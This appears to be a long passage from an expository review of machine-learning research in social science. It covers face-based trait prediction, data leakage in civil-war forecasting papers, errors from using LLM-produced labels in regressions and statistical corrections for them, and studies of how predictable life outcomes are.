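Andrews and colleagues argue that even a pattern that keeps turning up in new photographs may come from the way people collected the data, or may have another cause. They make the same argument about theory-free methods in general, and here it answers a reply that defenders of face reading can make, that such a pattern must reflect something real.

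A study by Kabir and colleagues (2020) shows how data collection can create a pattern. They reported 89.5 percent accuracy at sorting faces into normal, drug-addicted, autistic and criminal. They did not explain where the labels came from, but Andrews and colleagues think the labels probably came from typing those words into a search engine. All the people pictured as autistic in the paper appeared to have chromosomal disorders, which are not the same as autism, and searches for criminals return mostly mug shots. A model could separate such pictures reliably and still be useless for recognising autism or criminality.

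Even a real pattern may not reflect what the researchers meant to study. Safra and colleagues trained a program to rate how trustworthy faces look and applied it to European portraits from 1500 to 2000. The ratings rose over time, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that people had come to trust one another more. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy*, replied that looking trustworthy differs from trusting others or behaving well. Few people could afford a portrait, and those who could were mostly rich white men. The ratings may therefore have risen because wealthy sitters wanted to look friendlier or because painting styles changed. The program's ratings of photographs of real faces also correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.22).

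The rebuttal has some force, because a pattern that survives new samples is probably not luck and gives researchers a reason to look for its cause. Kosinski and colleagues argue that there are so many possible links between faces and politics that it would be extraordinary if none existed. This is plausible, but it supports only the claim that some link exists, perhaps a tiny one. It gives no reason to favor hormones, sunlight or the angle of the chin as the explanation.

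### Privacy and the EU's bans

Kosinski and his co-authors also defend their work as a warning. If software can infer private traits from an ordinary photograph, they say, people should know about it and governments should regulate it. This argument doesn't depend on why the models are accurate, because a model that detects camera angles would help a government identify gay men just as much as one that detects bone structure. As of 2024, 63 countries outlawed homosexuality and 11 of them punished it with death, according to Andrews and colleagues.

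But the warning holds only if the model works on the photographs such a government has. If Leuner's models worked partly by recognising dating sites, they would do worse on passport photographs. Most people the model flagged as gay would probably be straight, as in the base-rate example, though a government willing to persecute people might not care. Andrews and colleagues worry more that the studies encourage companies to sell such tools, whether or not the tools work.

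The European Union's AI Act has banned several of these uses since February 2025. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that sorts individuals by their faces or other biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religion, trade union membership or sexual orientation. The Act also bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, and it bans inferring emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on biometric sorting doesn't cover personality, so a hiring tool based on the Photo Big 5 would probably count as high-risk and face strict obligations rather than a ban. AI systems built solely for scientific research fall outside the Act.

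### Evidence that would settle the causal claims

Andrews and colleagues say that only controlled biological experiments could support a specific mechanism such as the hormone theory. This seems too strict, because nobody can ethically alter the hormones of unborn children to see who grows up gay. They themselves note that Newton could not experiment on the solar system. Researchers could instead measure hormones before or at birth, scan the children's faces in three dimensions once they are adults, and ask about their orientation. Guenzel and colleagues cite a study that did part of this and linked testosterone before birth to the shape of adult faces. If hormones explain the link between faces and orientation, they should also predict orientation, and faces should add little to the prediction among people with the same hormone exposure.

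Three-dimensional scans would largely remove the problem of camera angle in studies of politics. Scans of children could show whether facial differences come before political views, since views formed at 20 cannot have shaped a face at ten. Comparing identical twins could help test the role of genes. If the twin with the larger lower face tends to be more conservative, genetic differences can't explain the link.

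A fair test of whether a model can predict criminality from faces would use photographs taken before anyone's first arrest, with everyone in the same clothes and setting. It would also need a measure of offending that does not depend on the police, such as confidential surveys. The model would then have to predict offending among people of the same age and income.

The claim about pay would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give a few thousand of the MBA graduates a personality questionnaire and ask for their actual salaries. They could also send recruiters identical CVs with different photographs. If the photographs changed the recruiters' decisions, and the photo scores still predicted salaries among people with the same questionnaire results, the scores would mostly reflect what employers like to see. Personality would be the better explanation if the scores predicted salaries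 even for people whose employers hired them without seeing them, but not among people with the same questionnaire results.

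## When the accuracy figure itself is wrong

The dispute over face reading was mostly about how to interpret correct scores. In other research the scores themselves are wrong, often because of leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews of errors from 17 fields and counted 294 papers affected by leakage. By May 2024 their list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Reviewers of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. A 2001 review of 15 papers on family relations found that none had used held-out data.

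These counts can't be used to estimate how common leakage is overall, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected whatever reviews they could find. They treat the total as a minimum, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code. They also point out that the conclusions of a paper with leakage may still be right, though its evidence is not enough to support them.

### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight kinds of leakage. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a researcher who predicts people's votes from their tweets.

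| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher trains and scores the model on the same people. |
| Preparing all the data together | The researcher fills in missing ages using everyone's data, and only then sets some people aside for the test. |
| Choosing features on all the data | The researcher picks the 100 words that best separate the parties among everyone, including the test cases. |
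| Duplicates | The same person is in the dataset twice, once for training and once for testing. |
| Illegitimate features | The inputs include a record of who attended the winner's victory party. |
| Temporal leakage | The researcher claims to forecast elections but trains the model on 2024 and tests it on 2020. |
| Dependent cases | Husbands are in the training data and their wives are in the test data, but the claim is about strangers. |
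| Unrepresentative test set | The test covers only people who tweet about politics every day, but the claim is about all voters. |

Choosing features before the split is easy to overlook, but it carries any lucky matches with the test cases into the score.

Economists often work with panel data, which follow the same units over time. If they split such data at random, Germany in 2010 may be in the test set while Germany in 2009 and 2011 are in the training set. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* warns that this produces two kinds of leakage at once, because the model trains on data from later years and from the same country it has to predict.

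Hate-speech research has had a similar problem with the same users appearing in both the training and test data. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) describes datasets in which a few hundred users wrote all the hateful tweets. A model could score well by recognising the writers. To prevent this, one earlier team put all of a user's tweets on the same side of the split and capped how many each user could contribute. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate-speech detectors on tweets drawn at random from a single day and found that the usual academic test sets greatly overestimate how well the detectors work. Earlier writers did not count an unrepresentative test set as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan do, because it also inflates the score through correlations that do not hold in the population of interest.

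*Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, shows that overlap between an LLM's training text and a researcher's sample can also inflate the accuracy score.

### The civil-war papers

Political scientists have long used logistic regression to study civil wars. It multiplies each fact about a country, such as its income per head, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of civil war. More recently, some have turned to more flexible models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees that each sort countries by a series of yes-or-no questions. Several papers reported that such models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression did. If so, existing theories of civil war were probably missing something important, such as causes that matter only in combination.

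Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers on predicting civil war and found 12 that used held-out data and shared their complete code and data. Four contained errors, and these were exactly the four that claimed complex models predicted better than simpler ones. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), an earlier version of the study, explains the errors in each.

Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) had a test set with more than 95 percent of its values missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the rest of the data, but they ran it on the training and test data together and included the labels. The filled-in figure for a country's agricultural exports therefore depended on whether a war had broken out there. The export figures for war and peace overlapped heavily in the original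 data, but the filled-in training figures formed two separate groups. A random forest can learn that peaceful countries fall within a narrow range, but logistic regression cannot, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as exports increase.

Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with artificial data on income and war. The random forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more of the incomes and filled the gaps in the same way.

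Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the filled-in dataset. Wang's paper critiqued the study by Muchlinski and colleagues, but neither Wang nor a second team of critics noticed the faulty imputation. It remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply.

Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake. Their model's inputs practically revealed whether a civil war had begun, because they included other researchers' records of the same wars and the length of each war, which is blank if no war began.

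| Paper | Score | Complex model, before and after correction | Best logistic regression, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.95 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 99.0% → 97.4% | 98.7% → 97.2% |

The "before" figures are Kapoor and Narayanan's own reruns of the original analyses. In Wang's case, the complex model's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, and when they tested the models only on later years, logistic regression did better. Kaufman and colleagues had compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1 percent of the time. A rule that repeats last year's outcome is right 97.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than their corrected model.

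We can learn little about how predictable civil wars are from the corrected figures for the first paper, because almost all of its test data are still missing. But the older regressions did about as well as the complex models, even though political scientists had designed the regressions to explain past wars rather than forecast new ones. The four papers therefore give no good reason to think that the complex models captured anything that the older theories lacked.

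The reported advantage of a theory-based model was also doubtful. Blair and Sambanis (2020) chose their inputs on theoretical grounds and reported an AUC of 0.85, higher than those of four rival models. But their test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95 and found no statistically significant advantage over any of the rivals. Nine of the 12 papers included no significance tests or uncertainty estimates for such comparisons.

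None of the four leaks was visible in the published text. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by going through the code, and they propose a reporting checklist that would have exposed all four.

### When language models supply the labels

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead when social scientists use an LLM's labels in a regression. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often regressions on LLM labels lead to the wrong conclusion. The researchers had 18 LLMs produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on human labels and others on the LLMs' labels. They counted a conclusion from an LLM's labels as wrong if it differed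 from the human-label conclusion on whether the effect was statistically significant or on its direction.

The best models reached the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time and the smallest about 50 percent, hardly better than random labels at 53 percent. Each figure is the average of the error rates for two kinds of case. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o, the best model, found one 26 percent of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o was wrong 36 percent of the time, missing the difference in 32 percent of cases and reversing it in 4 percent. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some tasks involving ideology or the framing of an issue.

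The test is somewhat harsh. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM's labels give 0.06, the LLM counts as wrong, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but remained frequent far from it. About half of the hypotheses also came from splitting the texts by a keyword, which may not be what a researcher would test. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts that the human annotators disagreed about, which probably made the LLMs' job easier.

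Baumann and colleagues call such errors "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intends them. Someone who wants a particular result can easily get it. By choosing among 18 models and five prompts, the researchers could produce a significant effect for 94 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. They could also hide 98 percent of the real effects and reverse 68 percent. The false positives are so common because there are 90 combinations to try, and a single attempt has more than a one-in-four chance of producing one. Even with only the seven best models, the researchers could produce a false positive for about 70 percent of the hypotheses. A reader who sees only the final choice can't tell how many others were tried. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers report their models, settings and ways of extracting answers inconsistently.

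Careful prompting did little to prevent errors. Whether a prompt was detailed or included examples accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could explain. More capable models made fewer errors, so today's models would probably do better than the older GPT-4o.

Later studies suggest that the choice of model still matters. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that models with similar scores on a difficult test get different questions wrong. Any two models that answered more than 60 percent correctly gave different answers to between 16 and 38 percent of the questions. Yang and Wang then had eight LLMs re-score the essays from a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils. The programme's effect was 0.44 with human graders' scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 with the LLMs' scores. In a second case, about Russian state television,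 even the direction of the result depended on the model. Human coders had found that broadcasts tended to credit officials for good economic news. Coding by some LLMs reproduced this, while coding by others suggested that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that models err in different directions. A lenient model makes a social media site look safer than it is, and one that overuses neutral labels makes public opinion look less polarised. A researcher who switches models halfway through a project could reverse the conclusion without noticing.

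### How labels that are 90 percent accurate can mislead

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether rural politicians write more hostile tweets than urban ones. There are 500 tweets from each group, and 30 percent are hostile in both, so the true difference is zero. An LLM labels every urban tweet correctly, but it mistakes blunt rural expressions for hostility in 100 rural tweets. Its accuracy is 90 percent, since it labelled 900 of the 1,000 tweets correctly. But it labelled 50 percent of the rural tweets as hostile, so the researcher finds a gap of 20 percentage points that doesn't exist.

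In general, let $e$ be the machine label minus the correct label for a tweet. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (\bar{e}_{\text{rural}} - \bar{e}_{\text{urban}})$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error in each group. Accuracy counts how many errors there are, but the bias depends on where they fall. If the LLM had instead flipped a random 10 percent of the labels in each group, about 34 percent of both groups would look hostile and the measured gap would be close to zero. Random errors do still shrink a real gap, in this case by a fifth. The worst errors are those that depend on the variable under study, as when language software rejected more tweets in African-American English.

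Yang and Wang show in a simulation that the least accurate labeller can give the best estimate. They invented 10,000 patient records in which a new drug's effect on side effects, measured as a regression coefficient, was 1.0. A labeller who was 85 percent accurate and made random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two others were 94 percent accurate, but one missed more side effects among treated patients, which led to an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed more among untreated patients, which led to 1.43.

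### Correcting the bias with human labels

Researchers can remove this bias if people label a random sample of the same texts. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced one such method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It estimates a quantity from the machine labels, then adds a correction based on the texts that also have human labels, which *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the "rectifier". For the share of hostile tweets in a group, the estimate is

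$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the machine label, $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of tweets in the group and $n$ is the number with human labels. A label is 1 for hostile and 0 otherwise.

Suppose people label 50 of the 500 rural tweets and 50 of the 500 urban ones, chosen at random. The LLM labelled 26 of the 50 rural tweets as hostile and the people labelled 17, so the correction is −9/50, or −18 percentage points. The estimated share of rural tweets that are hostile falls from 50 to 32 percent. For the urban tweets, the LLM and the people agree on all 50, including 14 hostile ones, so the estimate stays at 30 percent.

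| Labels used | Estimated gap | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 machine labels | 20 points | 14 to 26 |
| 100 human labels | 6 points | −12 to 24 |
| Both, with the correction | 2 points | −10 to 14 |

The machine labels alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value of zero. Combining them with the human labels gives an interval that includes zero and is narrower than the one from the human labels alone.

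Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions. The researcher replaces each label with a corrected one,

$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

and runs the regression on those. Here $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled text $i$ and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that text $i$ had of getting into the human sample. In the example, $\pi_i$ is 0.1, so each tweet in the sample stands for ten. A rural tweet that the LLM called hostile and a person did not gets the value 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9. This is a strange value for one tweet, but the averages come out the same as before.

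The method works even with poor machine labels, although the confidence interval gets wider. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced it, reports low bias in 18 social science tasks and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. But the researcher has to know each text's chance of being selected for hand labelling, so they can't label only the easy texts. The method corrects the overall estimate, not the labels of individual texts.

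Studies differ on how much the machine labels add. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises that expert labels for 5 to 10 percent of the texts are typically enough to remove the bias and improve precision. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, one correction brought false positives down to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected methods missed many more real effects than simply mixing human and machine labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that used an LLM, though about 20 percent of the conclusions drawn from them were still wrong.

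These results are compatible, because an interval can contain the true value and still be too wide to rule out zero. A method can therefore have reliable intervals and still miss many effects. An LLM helps more when its labels match the human ones more closely. In the example, it labeled every urban tweet correctly, which is why it narrowed the interval so much.

### What the correction cannot fix

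Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If the people who label the tweets also mistake rural bluntness for hostility, the correction will be close to zero and the false gap will remain. If the instructions define partisanship by policy positions, the corrected estimate will measure policy positions, even if partisanship is an identity. More human labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong quantity.

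In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) found a case where labels can be true and still measure the wrong thing. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared the names of 995 public figures, and asked three recent LLMs to record only what each text stated or clearly implied. When a text contradicted the models' prior information about the public figure, all three followed the text. But some texts gave no relevant information, such as one that mentioned only that the person had joined a choir. With these texts, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the person had that figure's name than when the name was invented, although the correct answer was that the text gave no occupation. Telling the models that they would earn a bonus for specific answers made such errors more common.

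Nearly all of these labels were true of the celebrity, so checking them against an encyclopedia would not reveal the errors. Human annotators who recognise the name may make the same mistake, so comparing the LLM's labels with theirs might not reveal it either. In a study of whether newspapers mention the professions of female politicians less often than those of male ones, an LLM that filled in famous women's professions from memory would hide the very omission being studied. Wang and Song eliminated the errors by hiding the names or by warning the models that the person might share a name with someone famous, though both remedies made some gender labels worse.

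## How far people's lives can be predicted

When researchers properly test models that predict how people's lives will turn out, the models mostly score low. Some studies reported scores that were too high because of data leakage and faulty labels. Some researchers take the low scores as a sign that theories of society are poor. Others blame limited data, or doubt that anyone could predict individual lives much better.

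### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge, the contest among 160 teams, used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers visited or called the families at birth and when the child was one, three, five, nine and 15. They asked about health, money, relationships and school, tested the children and questioned their teachers. Researchers had published more than 750 articles based on these data by 2020.

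In 2017, before outsiders could see the age-15 data, Salganik and colleagues gave the teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and "grit", whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They received the outcomes for half of the families as training data. Nobody saw how the entries scored on the final test families until the contest ended.

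*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports best holdout R² scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and 0.03 to 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A baseline regression came close to these scores with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself or something close to it at age nine. Many entries did worse than this baseline.

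The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two entries that differed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes. Combining the entries helped little because all the teams tended to fail on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as a child with very low grades.

Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell and colleagues tried 484 from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and their elaborate procedure improved on a single-variable regression by a median of 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) and household income (0.53). But even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain over one variable was only 0.06.

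Outcomes measured with scales that combine several questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because random noise in the separate answers partly cancels out. Some of the failure therefore probably comes from noisy records of the outcomes, which would limit even a perfect theory's score.

### Irreducible error and learning error

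Two people can look identical in a dataset and still lead different lives. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, use this fact to split a model's error into two parts. Let $X$ be everything the model knows about a person, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat{f}(X)$ the prediction. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

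Suppose a third of the children with the same records get an average grade of 2, a third get 3 and a third get 4. The best single prediction is 3, with an average squared error of 0.67. No method can do better with these records, so this is the irreducible error. If a model predicts 2.5 instead, its average squared error is 0.92. The extra 0.25 is learning error, which comes from too few training cases or an unsuitable method.

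Adding more families to the data reduces the learning error but leaves the irreducible error unchanged. Adding more variables can reduce the irreducible error, but it may increase the learning error because the model has more to learn from the same number of families. A model with only 1,000 variables has 500,500 weights to estimate if it also includes every pair of variables, and the contest had 2,121 training families.

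The word "irreducible" can mislead. Yan and Rahal (2024) stress in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that the limit depends on the information available, so it doesn't show that an outcome is unpredictable in general. Lundberg and colleagues also define the term relative to the available information.

### What the families said

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far higher or lower than the contest's best model had predicted. The grades run from 1 to 4, and the names are pseudonyms.

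| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the interviews revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died after the age-nine survey, and her mother became depressed. |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent one term of online school in the basement, where he played video games. |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and several relatives supported her through a chaotic childhood. |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was violent, but "not very close" was the lowest answer on the survey. |

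All four cases illustrate irreducible error. The events in Bella's and Charles's lives came too late for the model to use. The survey could have asked about Lola's neighbour but did not, and it recorded Hennessey's situation too crudely. The researchers found no small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions for everyone. They base their argument for a large learning error mainly on the large number of variables and the small number of families.

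These accounts are open to Watts's complaint about stories that make sense in hindsight, since many children lose a parent and still keep up their grades. The lead interviewers did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which reduced the risk of leading questions, but the families knew how the child had done at school. The researchers also spoke to some children whose grades the model had predicted well, but 40 families are too few to show whether events such as losing a parent are rarer among those children. The interviews are a good source of hypotheses about what the survey missed, but they cannot show how much each source of error matters.

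### life2vec and Danish registers

Government registers cover far more people than any survey. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues used Danish records of jobs, income and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015. They turned each event into a kind of sentence, with "words" for a diagnosis, job type or income level, and each life into a dated sequence of these sentences. Their model, life2vec, learned from the sequences much as a language model learns from text.

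The main test was to predict who among people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years. The researchers scored the predictions with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11 percent better than the baselines, which included life tables, logistic regression and two other kinds of neural network. The model also predicted people's answers to ten questionnaire items on extraversion, though its scores were low. It beat another neural network by a statistically significant margin on four of the ten items.

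Savcisens and colleagues say their results challenge the limits suggested by the Fragile Families Challenge, and write that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible" with such detailed data. But death within four years and school grades six years later are different outcomes, and the two studies scored their predictions differently, so comparing them cannot show that better data or a better model would have made the earlier predictions accurate. Some of life2vec's mistakes also look hard to avoid. The researchers examined five people who died although the model had placed them among those most likely to survive. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

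Life2vec contributed more to method than to theory. It arranged 100 income levels in the right order without being given their meanings, and it placed related diagnoses and jobs near one another. A high income or a managerial job pushed its predictions toward survival, while being male or having a psychiatric diagnosis pushed them toward death. The familiarity of these patterns suggests that the model learned something sensible, but they do not explain why people die. The link between income and survival, for example, could exist because income protects health or because illness reduces income.

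### The Dutch fertility challenge

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes PreFer, a Dutch contest that allowed a more direct comparison of methods. In it, 147 researchers used information up to 2020 on people aged 18 to 45 to predict who would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Others used government registers of about six million people, four million of them for training.

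The organisers used the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of new parents the model finds, with precision, the share of its predicted parents who really have a child:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best register model found 64 percent of the new parents, and 55 percent of the people it picked had a child, so its F1 score was 0.59. The best survey model found 66 percent, and 91 percent of its picks were right.

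| Model | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Baseline with stated plans to have children | 0.64 | – |
| Transformer trained on life sequences, like life2vec | – | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | – | 0.57 |
| Best model (decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The best models scored three times as high as the demographic baseline, but this baseline was unusually weak. It predicted a child only when the estimated chance exceeded 50 percent, although just 15 percent of people in the registers had one. Several teams instead chose the cutoff that gave the highest F1. Predicting a child for everybody would give an F1 of 0.26 on the registers and 0.36 on the survey, better than the baseline on both.

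Predictions from a single survey question about people's plans to have children were much harder to beat, and only 38 percent of the survey models did so. When the organisers retrained two leading models without this information, the models' scores dropped substantially. Plans also seem to explain much of the survey's advantage over the registers, which do not record them. Births were more common in the survey, which tends to raise F1, but the best survey score was still 0.63 after the organisers matched the birth rates in the two datasets.

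Training the register models on more people would probably not have improved them much, because the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 cases. The remaining error of the contest's methods therefore seems to come mostly from missing information, chance, or patterns that none of them could learn.

Other researchers have reported more encouraging results with language models. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) found that small LLMs could effectively use Swedish records rewritten as text. Liu, Xi and colleagues (*LifeSentence*, 2026) trained a larger model on life histories from surveys, hoping that general knowledge from its earlier training would make up for the small samples. PreFer is better evidence on whether such models beat older methods, because it tested both on the same people. But it took place in 2024, and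 stronger models may do better.

### How much is chance

Human reproduction is one of the few areas where researchers can estimate the role of luck, because doctors know roughly how likely a couple is to conceive in a given month and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, having a partner, wanting a child and luck affected births. They then trained a model on the first three. Its remaining errors came from luck, so its score is an estimate of the upper limit on how accurately births can be predicted.

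The ceiling depends on how many births result from failed contraception. For the survey, it is 0.94 if 1 percent of births do and 0.86 if 17 percent do, which is the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned. As a rough estimate, this kind of luck accounts for between a quarter and three-fifths of the gap between the survey model's score and a perfect one, but less than a third of the gap for the best register model. The true ceiling may be lower, since people also change their minds, separate and lose jobs for reasons nobody can foresee. It could be higher if genes or health records can predict part of what the simulation treats as luck.

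Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, suggest that the modest scores may reflect "the inherent unpredictability of life outcomes". The simulation supports this only in part. It shows that luck matters, but the best models scored well below the ceiling, and one question about people's plans gave better predictions than decades of records on the whole population. The simulation also cannot show how much luck affects grades or evictions.

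### Whether weak predictions count against theories

Salganik and colleagues find it paradoxical that hundreds of articles suggest social scientists understand these families, yet nobody could predict their lives well. If prediction is the measure of understanding, as it largely is for Watts, then social scientists understand these families poorly. Another explanation is that theories concern averages and causes, which can be real even when individual outcomes are hard to predict.

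Suppose a city randomly selects 5,000 of 10,000 poor families for emergency help with rent. Without the help, 300 of 5,000 families are evicted. With it, only 150 are. The programme halves evictions, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. But the best prediction from knowing who got help is a 3 percent risk for one group and a 6 percent risk for the other. If $q$ is the share of families helped, $\delta$ the difference in risk and $\bar{y}$ the overall eviction rate, then

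$$R^2 = \frac{q(1-q)\,\delta^2}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.03^2}{0.045 \times 0.955} \approx 0.005$$

A theory that correctly identified this cause would be very useful to the city, though it would barely help anyone guess which family will be evicted. Lundberg and colleagues make the general point that researchers can estimate group averages well even when people within each group differ widely.

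This defence works for a theory about one cause, but less well for a claim to know most of the reasons some families are evicted and others are not. Suppose ten unrelated factors each halved the risk of eviction, each was present in half of all families, and the overall eviction rate stayed the same. Together they would give an R² of about 0.09, which no team reached for eviction. Either social scientists have not found that many strong causes, or the survey measured them badly, or the teams could not learn their effects from so few families.

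Even if their theories are about averages, social scientists do not necessarily forecast averages well. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams received past data and made monthly forecasts for trends such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. In the first, 86 teams forecast a full year, and in the second, 120 teams made forecasts after another six months of data had come in. On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical rules, such as projecting the historical average or a straight line, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams with expertise in the topic did better than others, as did teams that used simpler models.

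This result weakens the defence but does not refute it. A trend depends on many causes, and someone who knows the effect of one of them may not know how the others will change. The tournaments also ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, when forecasting was hard. Still, researchers who say their theories explain social change should be able to name some trend they can forecast better than they could by extending a straight line.

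Salganik and colleagues also suggest that existing theories may be correct but incomplete, because they do not explain why lives are hard to predict. This seems the most useful answer, provided that researchers do not attribute every failed prediction to chance. For example, a theory could predict in which groups people's lives differ most, and new data could prove it wrong. Lundberg and colleagues recommend studying differences within groups as well as between them.

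### How to tell the explanations apart

The cheapest test would be to ask new families about things that came up in the interviews, such as helpful neighbours and violence at home, and see whether the predictions improve. If they improve a lot, the old data lacked important information. Researchers could also add information from later years, one year at a time. If the predictions of grades at 15 improve sharply once a model includes data from ages 13 and 14, then events like the death of Bella's father explain much of the earlier failure.

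With full-population registers, researchers could estimate the irreducible error more directly by grouping thousands of people who share the same age, sex, income bracket and family situation, and measuring how much their outcomes differ. This would give the best achievable score for those variables, which economists also need to measure how complete a theory is. If a theory that uses the same variables came close to that score, its remaining errors would be due to missing information or chance, while a large gap would mean the theory itself was flawed.

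The claim that theories capture averages and causes needs a different test. Before a city or country introduces a policy, social scientists could publish forecasts of its average effect on each group, along with forecasts from a simple rule based on the effects of similar policies elsewhere. If the social scientists' forecasts were repeatedly more accurate, their theories would deserve credit even if nobody could predict what would happen to any one family.

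## Getting new theory out of opaque models

A neural network can contain tens of millions of adjustable numbers, and listing them would explain nothing. Researchers disagree about whether such an opaque model can still lead to a theory that people can state. Radford and Joseph warn that people who start from a model's output tend to produce folk theory. Others think a model can detect a pattern that people then put into words. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, accepts that off-the-shelf algorithms are unlikely to produce good theories, but argues that economists can adapt them to find out where economic theories fail and what those theories are missing.

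### Measuring what a theory leaves out

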